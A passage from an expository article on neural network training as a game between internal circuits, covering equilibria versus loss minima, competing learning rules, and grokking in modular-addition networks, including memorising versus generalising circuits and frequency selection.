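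Conversely, a minimum of the loss may be only a local equilibrium. A local minimum rules out gains from small changes, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires that no player can gain from a change of any size. For example, the one-weight loss (w² − 1)² + 0.05(w + 1)² has a minimum of 0 at w = −1 and another of about 0.2 near w = 0.97. A player at the second point would gain by moving to the first, but gradient descent cannot get there. This problem does not arise in the two-weight network because, as *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* shows, the loss of a network with no nonlinear activation functions is convex in each unit's own weights when the others are fixed.

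The table compares four kinds of resting point. It leaves out decay, because Schuurmans and Zinkevich limit the weights by caps instead of penalties.

| Point | Equilibrium if payoffs are minus the loss? | Equilibrium with helpers and antagonist? | Can gradient descent end there from a random start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest minimum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Higher minimum | Locally, and sometimes fully | Yes | Yes |
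| a = b = 0 in the two-weight network | Yes, though each weight is indifferent | Yes | Almost never |
| w = 0 under the loss (w² − 1)² | No | Yes | Almost never |

Training therefore ends at only some of the Nash equilibria, and it can also end at states that are not Nash equilibria. In a game with a shared loss, minima of that loss describe these end states better.

### When the safer outcome is the worse one

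In the stag hunt, players can settle on hunting hare because it is safe. A crude circuit might similarly beat a better one because it depends less on the rest of the network. Whether this can happen under a shared loss depends on how many players have to coordinate.

A symmetric game with two players, two options and one common payoff can be described with three numbers. Both players get u if both choose A, v if both choose B, and m if their choices differ. If u and v are both larger than m, both matching choices are equilibria. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option expects (u + m)/2 from A and (m + v)/2 from B. The m cancels, so A has the higher expected payoff exactly when u is larger than v. The risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore also the payoff-dominant one.

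They differ in the ordinary stag hunt because a mismatch hurts only the hunter who went for the stag. If the hunters pool their catch and divide it equally, playing safe loses its advantage. Each hunter then gets 1.5 after a mismatch, 4 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare, so hunting stag is better whenever the other hunter does so with probability above 3/8, compared with 3/4 when each keeps what he catches.

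This result does not carry over to larger groups. Suppose four hunters pool their catch and can catch the stag only if all four hunt it, in which case each gets 4. Otherwise, each hare, still worth 3, adds 0.75 to everyone's share. A hunter who thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of hunting stag expects 1.625 from hunting stag and 1.875 from hunting hare. The worse equilibrium is now the safer one, even though the hunters have identical payoffs. Stag becomes the better option only if each of the others hunts it with a probability above about 0.57.

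The four hunters face the same difficulty as the chain of three weights. When a mechanism does nothing useful until many parts are in place, developing any one part early does little to reduce the loss, so a simpler alternative can prevail even though all the parts share that loss. This puts a circuit with many interdependent parts at a disadvantage to one whose parts are useful separately. The disadvantage comes from the starting point, since a network that began with the parts already strong enough would keep the better circuit.

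Limits on training can also favour the worse outcome. A run may stop while the better circuit is still growing. The learning rate η matters too, because near a minimum where the loss has curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.1 and the curvature is 5, the distance halves at every step. If the curvature is 30, the factor is −2, so the weights overshoot by more each time and leave the minimum. The weights can therefore settle in a broad minimum even when a narrower one nearby has a lower loss.

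### Learning rules without a common payoff

Players can conflict more deeply only when no single potential can represent their payoffs. In a generative adversarial network, for example, engineers train two networks against each other, each with its own loss. The generator produces imitation data, and the discriminator tries to tell it from real data. Payoffs can also differ between training examples.

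Balduzzi and colleagues analyse games in which each player controls some weights and follows the slope of its own loss. For each pair of players, they compare how much a change in either player's weights alters the slope that the other follows. The game has a potential if the two effects are equal everywhere, and they call it Hamiltonian if the effects are always equal and opposite. Any game's matrix of these effects is the sum of a potential part and a Hamiltonian part.

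In the simplest Hamiltonian example, the first player controls x and has the loss xy, while the second controls y and has the loss −xy. When each player follows the slope of its own loss downhill, the first reduces x at a rate equal to y, and the second increases y at a rate equal to x. For very small steps, the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium at x = y = 0 forever, keeping x² + y² constant. With a learning rate η, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the point slowly spirals outwards.

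Balduzzi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a generative adversarial network trained on data from 16 clusters. Under ordinary simultaneous gradient descent, the generator's output collapsed onto some of the clusters and later hopped between them. When they added a correction for the circling part, the generator converged to all 16 clusters. But opposed payoffs do not always cause circling. In their example, a player with the loss x² + y² and an opponent with the loss −(x² + y²) have a potential, x² − y², because neither player's choice affects the slope of the other's loss.

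A single loss always meets the test for a potential, because changing one weight affects the loss's slope along a second weight exactly as much as changing the second affects the slope along the first. With small enough steps, gradient descent on a fixed loss never increases that loss, so it cannot make two circuits alternate forever. A lasting cycle between circuits in an ordinary network would need another cause, such as large steps, gradient noise or changing data.

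Brains may learn by rules that do not follow the slope of any loss. Fan and Mysore (2026), in *Neural Learning as a Game Induced by Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, examine one family of such rules, in which a connection strengthens or weakens according to the time between spikes in the sending and receiving neurons. In their model, the players are several neurons that send spikes to a single receiving neuron, and each player's strategy is the strength of its connection. After averaging over random spikes and simplifying the receiving neuron's response, they find that the strengths w change at a rate proportional to Aw, where A is a fixed matrix describing how each connection affects the growth of every other.

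This table also splits into two parts. In the first, any two connections have equal effects on each other, which gives a potential game in which all the connections raise a common quantity. In the second, the effects are equal and opposite, which gives a zero-sum game in which one connection's gain is another's loss. The mix depends on two curves, one giving the change in a connection for each time gap between spikes and the other giving the receiving neuron's electrical response over time to an incoming spike. Any curve splits into an even part, which is the same forwards and backwards in time, and an odd part, which changes sign when time is reversed. Combining two even parts or two odd parts produces the potential game, while combining an even part with an odd part produces the zero-sum game.

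Fan and Mysore simulated two sending neurons that fired in the same random pattern, one slightly later than the other. When both curves were even, the common quantity rose as predicted. When they replaced the timing curve with an odd one, the two strengths cycled and the neurons' payoffs moved in opposite directions. They then varied the mixture and measured what share of the interaction was competitive, which closely matched their formula, with an agreement score of 0.991 out of a possible 1. They add that a real excitatory connection cannot become inhibitory, so in a brain the cycle would stop when one strength reached zero, eliminating that player.

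Fan and Mysore describe learning in which the parts of a network have opposed interests, which gradient descent on one loss does not produce. Their evidence comes from equations and simulations of a very small circuit, in which the players are single connections with no task to perform. It shows that the choice of learning rule can create or remove conflict between parts of a network, but not that such conflict occurs between whole mechanisms.

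### Games over momentary activity

Two of the games described earlier, over the activity in a network with fixed weights, can also lack a potential, but this isn't evidence about training. *The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria* proves that its game between layers need not have a potential when there are three or more layers. In that game, the network's final output repeatedly returns to the first layer as a new input. The paper also describes a game over weights, but it gives each layer its own target output, whereas ordinary training has a target only for the final answer.

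In *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits*, all the neurons lower one common energy if the two neurons in every pair affect each other equally. Excitatory neurons raise the activity of others and inhibitory neurons reduce it, so a network that connects the two kinds cannot be symmetric, and each neuron instead lowers its own energy. The mathematics resembles that of Fan and Mysore, but the connections here are fixed. One network can have both a game over weights and a game over activity. For example, gradient descent on a single loss may bring the weights of a network with feedback connections to a minimum, while the activity in the trained network keeps oscillating.

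## Memorising and generalising circuits during grokking

Grokking is a good test of whether circuits compete, because researchers know exactly what one of the circuits computes. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a fully trained modular-addition network gets its answers, then looked for traces of that method earlier in training. They wanted to find out whether the generalising circuit grows alongside the memorising one or appears only when test accuracy jumps.

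### The generalising circuit before the jump

The finished network adds numbers by rotation. It represents a number a as the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It does the same with b and combines the two to get the angle for a + b. For each possible answer c, it then computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. One frequency does not separate the answers well. With k = 1, for instance, the numbers on either side of the correct answer still get 0.998. The network therefore sums the cosines for several frequencies, which makes the correct answer stand out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies. Which frequencies a network uses depends largely on its starting weights.

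The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except the five. They could therefore divide the output into two parts at any stage of training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain, and measures how well the generalising circuit performs alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are removed, and measures how well the rest of the network performs.

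The network memorised during the first 1,400 passes through the data, as the excluded loss fell along with the training loss while the restricted loss stayed high. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose as the network shifted from stored answers to rotation. Its accuracy stayed the same, and neither the training loss nor the loss on unseen pairs changed much. The loss on unseen pairs dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the total size of the weights also fell steeply. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup, because weight decay removes what is left of the memorising circuit, whose stored answers had been interfering with the correct ones on unseen pairs.

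This is strong evidence that the two mechanisms coexist for thousands of passes and that the jump comes late in a gradual process. But Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. The measures can't forecast a jump in a network that nobody has yet understood. The memorising circuit is also less well defined than the rotation circuit, since it is whatever remains after subtracting that circuit.

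### Efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that training replaces the memorising circuit, even though it already answers every training example correctly, because the generalising circuit does the same with smaller weights.

The network gives every possible answer a score, known as a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer scores s and the other 112 score 0. The correct answer has probability e^s/(e^s + 112), which is 57 per cent at s = 5 and 99.5 per cent at s = 10. So even with perfect accuracy, a network can reduce its loss by scaling up all its scores. Larger scores normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training settles where this penalty balances the gain from larger scores.

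A circuit's efficiency is how large an output it produces for a given size of its weights. At the point of balance, a more efficient circuit should be stronger, because it gets more output for the same penalty. Varma and colleagues conclude that three conditions are enough for grokking:

- The network can form both a generalising circuit and a memorising circuit that fit the training data.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
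- Training builds the generalising circuit more slowly.

The memorising circuit develops first, and the generalising circuit takes over later. Varma and colleagues leave open why generalising circuits develop slowly. It may be because their parts depend on one another, as in the chain of three weights, where no weight helps much until the others have grown.

Relative speed seems to control whether there is a delay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how fast networks of different sizes memorise and generalise, then used the trends to predict where grokking would occur. As predicted, the range of sizes that consistently grokked shrank as the modulus grew. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed a delay in all ten of its runs. The predicted cut-off, a modulus of about 168, was only approximate, since five cases of grokking occurred above it.

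### A simulation with two circuits

To check that the three conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two adjustable strengths, w_G for the generalising circuit and w_M for the memorising one. Each circuit is a fixed table of scores. Both tables give 1 to the correct answer on every training example and 0 to the other answers. On unseen examples, the generalising table still gives 1 to the correct answer, while the memorising table gives 1 to a wrong one. The network's scores are

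scores = w_G × (generalising table) + w_M × (memorising table)

On a training example, the correct answer therefore scores w_G + w_M. With 113 possible answers, and with λ for the strength of weight decay, the training loss in the form they use for their theorem is

L = log(1 + 112e^−(w_G + w_M)) + (λ/2)(P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ))

P_G and P_M are the weight sizes that the generalising and memorising circuits need for a strength of 1, so a smaller P means a more efficient circuit. The exponent κ describes how output grows with weight size. In a simple network of κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. A strength of w therefore needs weights of size proportional to w^(1/κ), and the decay penalty depends on the square of that size.

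On an unseen example, the correct answer scores w_G and one wrong answer scores w_M, so the loss without the penalty is

log(1 + e^(w_M − w_G) + 111e^−w_G)

The network gets unseen examples right only when w_G is larger than w_M.

To control how fast each circuit grew, Varma and colleagues made its strength the product of two factors, so a circuit whose factors start small grows slowly. The memorising circuit's factors started at 0 and 1, and the generalising circuit's at 0 and 0.005. In the main run, P_G was 1, P_M was 2, κ was 1.2 and λ was 0.005. The memorising circuit grew first, but the generalising circuit became significant by about step 2,500 and then largely replaced the memorising one. The loss on unseen examples fell after a long delay. When they raised P_G to 4, which made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, the generalising circuit never grew during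 the run. When both circuits started with the same factors, the loss on unseen examples fell along with the training loss, so there was no grokking.

Varma and colleagues present the simulation as a check on the logic, not as a quantitative model. In a real network, the circuits also change. In one run they examined, the scores they attributed to both circuits rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the total size of the weights fell, so training was making the circuits more efficient as well as adjusting their strengths.

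### Why more data makes memorising costlier

If a researcher adds one example to a trained network's training set, a generalising circuit will almost always get it right already and does not need to change. A memorising circuit needs additional weights to store the answer. Memorising should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, but the efficiency of generalising should stay constant.

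With only a few examples, memorising is presumably more efficient than generalising. The two should be equally efficient at some larger, critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues expect grokking above that size if training lasts long enough. They tested the theory mainly on addition modulo 113, using one-layer transformers and the full training set for every update.

To measure efficiency, they needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They obtained memorising networks by giving the training pairs random answers, which leaves no rule to learn. For generalising networks, they trained on large sets and kept the networks in which rotation accounted for more than 95 per cent of the size of the scores. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce scores of a given size, while the size of the weights the generalising networks needed did not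 change. Efficiency also varied considerably between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

The theory also predicted that grokking could run backwards, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs collapsed to nearly zero, even though training had introduced no new examples. Final accuracy dropped sharply below a certain subset size, which was almost the same whatever the strength of weight decay. The theory requires this, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. They found the same pattern in most of the other tasks they tried.

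Near the critical size, the network's output might also depend on both circuits. Varma and colleagues looked for this by training 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six ended in what they call semi-grokking, a delayed rise to partial accuracy (83 per cent in one case). Others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully. One, trained on 1,532 examples, rose to about 55 per cent after 8 million passes, stayed there for 10 million more, and then reached 100 per cent.

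Ungrokking is the more persuasive result because it reverses the usual direction of change and because Varma and colleagues had predicted from their theory how it would depend on weight decay. Semi-grokking was rare, and they say their theory allowed it but did not require it.

### The simulation as a game

The simulation becomes a game if each circuit is a player that sets its own strength and both receive minus the loss. Leaving decay aside, a small increase in either strength reduces the loss at the rate

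112/(112 + e^(w_G + w_M))

This is 0.99 when both strengths are zero, about 0.5 when they add up to 4.7, and 0.005 when they add up to 10. It depends only on the sum, so growth in one circuit reduces what the other can gain. The circuits are substitutes, like the two in the earlier example that had to produce a total of 1. Every division of the total was equally good in that example, but here the decay penalty determines the division.

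A small increase in a circuit's strength w raises its penalty at the rate

(λ/κ) P² w^(2/κ − 1)

If κ is below 2, this marginal cost is zero at w = 0 and rises with w. A circuit with no strength can always reduce the loss by growing a little, so neither circuit can be absent at equilibrium. The loss is also bowl-shaped in the two strengths, so it has only one minimum. At that point both circuits have the same marginal cost, which gives

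w_G/w_M = (P_M/P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

With κ = 1.2, the exponent is 3. The memorising circuit needs weights twice as large, so the generalising circuit ends up 2³ = 8 times as strong. For a decay strength of λ = 0.005, the generalising circuit has a strength of about 7.8 and the memorising circuit about 1.0. The ratio does not depend on λ, so λ affects how strong the circuits are but not which is stronger.

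If κ is above 2, the marginal penalty from weight decay is infinite at w = 0 and falls as w increases, so strengthening a circuit that is already strong adds less penalty than starting an absent one. Unless decay is too strong, either circuit alone is then a stable outcome. With κ = 3 and the other values unchanged, the generalising circuit alone settles at a strength of about 11.9, with a total loss of 0.014, and the memorising circuit alone at about 10.5, with a total loss of 0.051.

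The memorising outcome is worse for both players, but it is a full Nash equilibrium. While the memorising circuit's strength stays at 10.5, giving the generalising circuit any positive strength cannot reduce the loss. The loss can fall only if the memorising circuit weakens at the same time. If strength shifts from the memorising circuit to the generalising one while their total stays constant, the loss rises slightly until about 0.16 has shifted, then starts to fall. Gradient descent that begins close to the memorising outcome will not cross this barrier.

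These results agree with a theorem that Varma and colleagues prove for circuits with identical outputs on the training data. Under ordinary weight decay, the theorem shows that the loss is lowest at a mixture when κ is below 2, in the same proportions as above, and with all the strength in the most efficient circuit when κ is 2 or more. The theorem covers only the lowest point, so it does not rule out a higher minimum like the one with the memorising circuit alone. That minimum appears only when κ is strictly above 2. At exactly 2, each circuit's weight-decay penalty grows in proportion to its strength, so shifting strength to the more efficient circuit always lowers the loss.

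The same change occurs in the earlier chains of weights. A chain of two equal weights has κ = 2 and a chain of three has κ = 3, and only the longer chain can get stuck at zero. In the two-circuit game with κ = 3, the state with both circuits at zero is also stable, but its basin of attraction is tiny.

The experiments look more like the game with κ below 2, although transformers pass information through several sets of weights in a row, which might suggest a κ above 2. Varma and colleagues continued training grokked networks on data subsets of different sizes and compared the two circuits' final scores. The ratio of generalising to memorising scores rose steadily with the size of the subset, over six orders of magnitude, with no sign that one circuit had to displace the other completely. A single κ may be too simple to describe a network whose circuits share weights and change as they grow.

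### A choice between outcomes or a slow approach to one

If generalising and memorising were both stable outcomes, a grokked network should keep generalising after it loses most of its training data. In the game with κ = 3, reducing P_M makes memorising the better outcome but leaves the generalising outcome stable, so a network that starts there stays there unless something pushes it out. The networks in the ungrokking experiments left the generalising state without any gradient noise. With small training sets, then, the end state depends on the current data and not on the network's history. The reliable switch from memorising to generalising suggests the same when data is plentiful.

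Near the critical size, a network's training history affects the result. One network that Varma and colleagues trained from random weights on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70 per cent accuracy. Networks that had first learned the full table ended at about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. In every run they checked, starting from a generalising network also led to a lower final training loss than starting from random weights. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the path of training affect which circuits the network finds.

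This could mean that both outcomes are stable over some range of dataset sizes, or that the networks trained from scratch had not finished training. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of their partly generalising runs would have generalised fully with more training, and the network that stayed at 55 per cent for 10 million passes shows that a plateau can be misleading. A direct test would train a grokked network and a new one on the same 1,500 examples for much longer. If they still ended in different states, the case for two equilibria would be much stronger.

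Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel proposed that grokking is a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. Water can remain liquid below its freezing point because liquid and ice are separate stable states with a barrier between them. In their theory, as summarised in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), a two-layer network has one minimum for memorising and another for generalising, and changing the regularisation can reverse which is more stable. Their simulations also showed hysteresis, in which the system's state depends on the direction from which it arrived.

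In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether grokking is a true transition by comparing tasks of different sizes, because a gradual change can look abrupt in a single system. As the system grows, a true transition becomes sharper, stays at about the same point, and shows ever larger fluctuations around that point. Bi and colleagues used the modulus as the size and trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 moduli, from 53 to 251, and ten training fractions. At the end of each run, they measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in its five main directions.

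The statistical curves for different moduli crossed when the training set contained about 39 per cent of the addition table. In a finer sweep with moduli up to 397, they crossed at about 42 per cent. Variation between runs also kept growing with the modulus, and a formula for continued growth fitted the data much better than one for growth that levels off. This is good evidence against a gradual change, at least in this set-up.

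A sharp transition can occur with only one equilibrium at any moment, however. In the two-circuit game with κ = 1.9, a circuit that needs weights only 10 per cent smaller than its rival's ends up about 55 times as strong, so a small change in efficiency can transfer control almost completely. If there were two equilibria, runs near the boundary should split into two groups, one memorising and one generalising. Bi and colleagues found a single cluster at the points they show for the two largest moduli. Another of their statistics gave some support to a first-order transition, so they left the type of transition unresolved.

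Bi and colleagues' boundary is also unlikely to be Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised when trained on 30 per cent of the table, and some in the semi-grokking experiment did so on 12 to 16 per cent. Bi and colleagues stopped training after at most 40,000 steps, whereas the semi-grokking experiment ran for millions of passes, so their boundary may partly mark where generalising becomes too slow to finish in time.

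### Grokking as slow relaxation

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation that doesn't require a barrier, in which memorising is like cooling a liquid very quickly. The liquid's molecules can lose their mobility before they settle into an orderly arrangement, forming a glass that drifts extremely slowly towards a more stable state. In this analogy, training quickly reduces the loss, the slopes become very small, and the network then moves slowly towards a solution that generalises.

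Zhang and colleagues looked for a barrier between memorising and generalising by estimating the volume of the space of possible weights that corresponds to each combination of training loss and accuracy on unseen examples. They used one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 67, with half of each table for training. In both tasks that showed grokking, they found a route from memorising to generalising that stayed at low training loss and avoided regions of unusually small volume. They conclude that the memorising state is not even temporarily stable, and that grokking is slow because ordinary training explores the space of weights inefficiently.

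This supports the idea of a slow approach to one outcome, but the map has only two dimensions. Networks with the same loss and accuracy can have very different weights. Gradient descent might not be able to follow a route that looks open on the map, since a barrier could lie in a direction the map averages away. Bi and colleagues also argue that their common crossing point and growing fluctuations fit a transition better than a general slowdown.

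Zhang and colleagues raise a separate problem for the efficiency theory. Their training method, WanD, adds random motion to help the network explore. With this method, a network learning addition modulo 67 generalised after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while the overall size of its weights kept growing to about 175. An earlier method for preventing grokking, which they also tested, held that size at 30. Networks can therefore generalise with large weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest defining efficiency by volume instead, because a circuit that uses few weights leaves the rest free to vary. A related account of grokking uses the local learning coefficient, which measures how this volume shrinks around a solution.

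WanD shows that small weights are not necessary for generalising. It doesn't refute the claim that weight decay favours efficient circuits, because it uses no weight decay. The method is still a prototype. Its settings need careful tuning, and it shows some instability close to generalisation.

Other researchers still defend the idea of a barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network stays in a low-accuracy state until gradient noise carries it over the barrier. Deliberately trapping a network in such a state reproduced features of grokking. Escape through gradient noise may explain some cases, but the networks studied by Nanda and colleagues and by Varma and colleagues grokked without it.

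### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency theory relies on weight decay to penalise the memorising circuit, and plenty of evidence shows that decay matters. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured how long networks took to grok modular addition and division. According to its fitted formula, doubling the decay shortens the time by about a third, while halving the training set makes it about four times as long. By the time the networks generalised, the overall size of their weights had typically fallen to 42 per cent of its value at memorisation. The study also reports a minimum decay strength below which networks never generalise, however long they train, but it counted every run that had not generalised within 150,000 steps as a failure.

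Sager and colleagues found that, with a standard training method, none of five networks without decay generalised on addition modulo 31 within 15,000 passes, while all those with moderate decay did. With too much decay, the networks could not fit the training examples. In a much smaller network, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that 20 per cent of runs grokked addition modulo 10 without decay, 90 per cent did so with a decay of 0.1, and none did with a decay of 1. Decay usually helps, but some networks grok without it, as Power and colleagues had seen in their million-step run.

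Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their theory, but argue that the theory is incomplete, not wrong. They suggest that gradient descent may have a built-in tendency towards efficient solutions, and that the speed of grokking may depend on the sum of that tendency and weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows as weight decay gets weaker but does not always disappear. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

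*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives weight decay a different role. A network that already answers every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, without learning anything new. Eventually the scores become so large that rounding errors stop learning. On this account, weight decay helps mainly by preventing this scaling and the resulting errors. The paper also notes that other researchers have seen grokking without regularisation when the loss is the squared error. Decay could therefore speed up grokking even if the two circuits were equally efficient. Unlike the efficiency theory, this account does not by itself explain why a smaller training set makes a grokked network return to memorising.

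*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained networks without weight decay for even longer, about 10 million steps, and found that networks which had grokked later lost their ability to generalise. Ungrokking cannot explain this loss, because the training data did not change. If gradient descent has a built-in tendency towards the generalising circuit, it was not enough to keep these networks there. Generalisation may therefore be only temporary without weight decay.

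## Selection by starting point: which of many equally good solutions survives

A memorising circuit gives wrong answers on unseen pairs, so its decline during grokking may only mean that a better circuit replaced it. The choice of frequencies is a purer case of selection, because many sets let a network add correctly. Networks with different starting weights end up with different sets.

### Why many sets of frequencies would do

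A network that learns addition modulo 59 usually gives each number its own list of adjustable values, called an embedding. After training, parts of the embedding place the numbers on circles, one for each frequency k that the network uses to add by rotation. Frequencies k and 59 − k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are 29 possible circles. The numbers follow their usual order around the k = 1 circle and the order 0, 30, 1, 31 and so on around the k = 2 circle, but both circles work equally well for addition.

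Suppose that training on the complete addition table modulo 59 ends at a network with four circles. Doubling every number turns one true sum into another, since a + b = c implies 2a + 2b = 2c. Moving each number's weights to its double therefore changes the network's frequencies but not its loss or weight size. Because 59 is prime, repeating this step produces 29 different sets of frequencies before the original one returns. If one of them is a stable end state of training, so are the other 28. When the network trains on only part of the table, the sets are equally good only on average, since a given selection of pairs may suit some frequencies better than others.

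A set still needs enough circles, because one circle barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong ones. With circles at frequencies 3, 15 and 17, the correct answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than about 1.94. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that random frequencies are enough if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct answer ahead of every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. There are 23,751 ways to choose four of the 29 possible frequencies.

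### Which circles survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, compared the circles to species that compete for limited resources. Their network had an embedding of 128 values for each number, followed by two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They trained it on 80 per cent of the addition table modulo 59, with strong weight decay, and tracked each frequency's signal, which is its strength in the embedding. A random embedding contains all 29 frequencies at roughly similar strength. By the end of training, only three to five still had a large signal, and the rest had fallen to almost zero.

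To see whether the initial embedding predicts which frequencies survive, they generated ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training pairs. Frequencies with a stronger initial signal survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between signal and survival rate. That rate is an average over many runs, though, and a frequency that started strong could still die out in a single run.

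The correlation alone would not show that the initial signal affects which frequencies survive. The best evidence that it does comes from an experiment in which Ding and colleagues changed the signal directly. They enlarged or shrank one frequency in a random embedding, left the others alone and trained the network. A frequency that started well above the average survived in nearly every run, and one that started well below it rarely did.

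How fast a signal changes in the first few steps also helps predict which frequencies survive. A simple classifier that used a frequency's initial signal and its early rate of change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency dies would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is impressive only if the test contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

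If the data and the order of updates are fixed, training is deterministic, so the starting weights determine which frequencies survive. A frequency's odds of surviving depend heavily on a single number that is available before training begins. That number isn't enough to predict the exact set of survivors, because the same embedding led to different sets when the other weights and the training pairs changed.

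### Circles that need each other

The network needed several circles to perform well, although the comparison with species suggests that each circle would do best without the others. Ding and colleagues tested this by removing all but one, two or three circles. With one, the network could not do the task. With two, its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

They also tried to force training to use fewer circles. They identified the strongest frequency at the end of a completed run, then restarted training with every other frequency removed from the initial embedding. Some of the missing frequencies came back, and the network finished with four circles. When they kept the two strongest frequencies, the network finished with only those two and reached a low loss sooner than the unrestricted network. When they kept two random frequencies instead, it finished with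 at least three circles. Two circles can therefore be enough, but apparently only if the other starting weights suit those frequencies.

He and colleagues measured the benefit of using more frequencies in hand-built networks for addition modulo 23, each with 128 neurons of equal strength. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and practically zero with all 11. Adding frequencies lowered the loss even though it left fewer neurons for each one.

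Some combinations of frequencies are worse than others. McCracken and colleagues trained networks from 100,000 random starts, and each frequency appeared about equally often. Symmetry implies this for a prime modulus such as 89. Multiplying every number by 3, 5 or any other number from 1 to 88 preserves true sums just as doubling does, and for any two frequencies there is a multiplier that turns one into the other. But the frequencies within a given network were not independent. With a modulus of 91, networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to use 1 or 4. They suggest that frequencies related in this way raise the scores of the same wrong answers. A circle's value therefore depends on which other circles are present, as a player's payoff in a game depends on what the other players do.

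It is less clear what resource the circles compete for. Ding and colleagues treat the size of the embedding as the resource, and more circles survived as they increased it from 16 to 128 values per number. But McCracken and colleagues found that extra layers, and in some settings extra neurons, led to fewer frequencies, so a bigger network does not necessarily keep more of them. Weight decay had a clearer effect. When Ding and colleagues trained without it, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise. Fewer survived as they increased the decay from zero.

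### Competition equations

Ecologists describe interacting species with the Lotka–Volterra equations. For two equally matched competitors of sizes x and y, a simple version is

rate of change of x = x(1 − x − ay)

rate of change of y = y(1 − y − ax)

Each species grows in proportion to its size, and members of both species slow that growth. The number a measures how strongly a member of the other species slows it compared with a member of its own. If x and y are the two species' sizes, the logarithm of x/y changes at the rate (a − 1)(x − y), so a lead widens if a is above 1 and narrows if a is below 1.

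With a = 1.5, there are two stable outcomes. In each, one species reaches a size of 1 and the other disappears. The species that starts larger survives, even if the two start at 0.11 and 0.10. Both can also stay at 0.4 each, but the smallest imbalance grows. With a = 0.5, a rare species can grow even when the other is at full size, and both end at 2/3 from any start in which both are present.

These equations fit the earlier account of games with a shared payoff. The bracket in each equation is the slope of x + y − x²/2 − y²/2 − axy with respect to that equation's variable, and this expression serves as the common payoff of two players who set x and y. With a = 1.5, the payoff is 0.5 when one species has taken over and 0.4 at the balanced point. The balanced point is an unstable Nash equilibrium, like the zero state of the two-weight network. Any small disturbance that favours one species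 moves the system away from it.

In the earlier model, where a circuit's strength is the product of two equal weights and the loss is the squared error, two circuits follow these same equations after rescaling. If their outputs have the same average size and match the correct answers equally well, a is the correlation between the outputs. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so neither circuit can exclude the other. They coexist when a is below 1 and are interchangeable when a equals 1. The scores from circles of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so a is 0 and each circle would grow as if it were alone, which means that something other than this competition must explain why most circles vanish.

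Weight decay acting through several layers is one candidate explanation. In the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues, the penalty on a circuit of strength w is proportional to w^(2/κ), where κ is roughly the number of successive sets of weights. If m equally efficient circles share a fixed total strength, the total penalty is proportional to m^(1 − 2/κ). At κ = 2, the penalty doesn't depend on the number of circles, so the benefit of variety favours keeping them all. At κ = 3, the penalty for a network with 29 circles is nearly twice that for a network with four. Starting an absent circle would also raise the penalty steeply, so many different small sets of circles could be stable, and the starting weights would determine which set survives.

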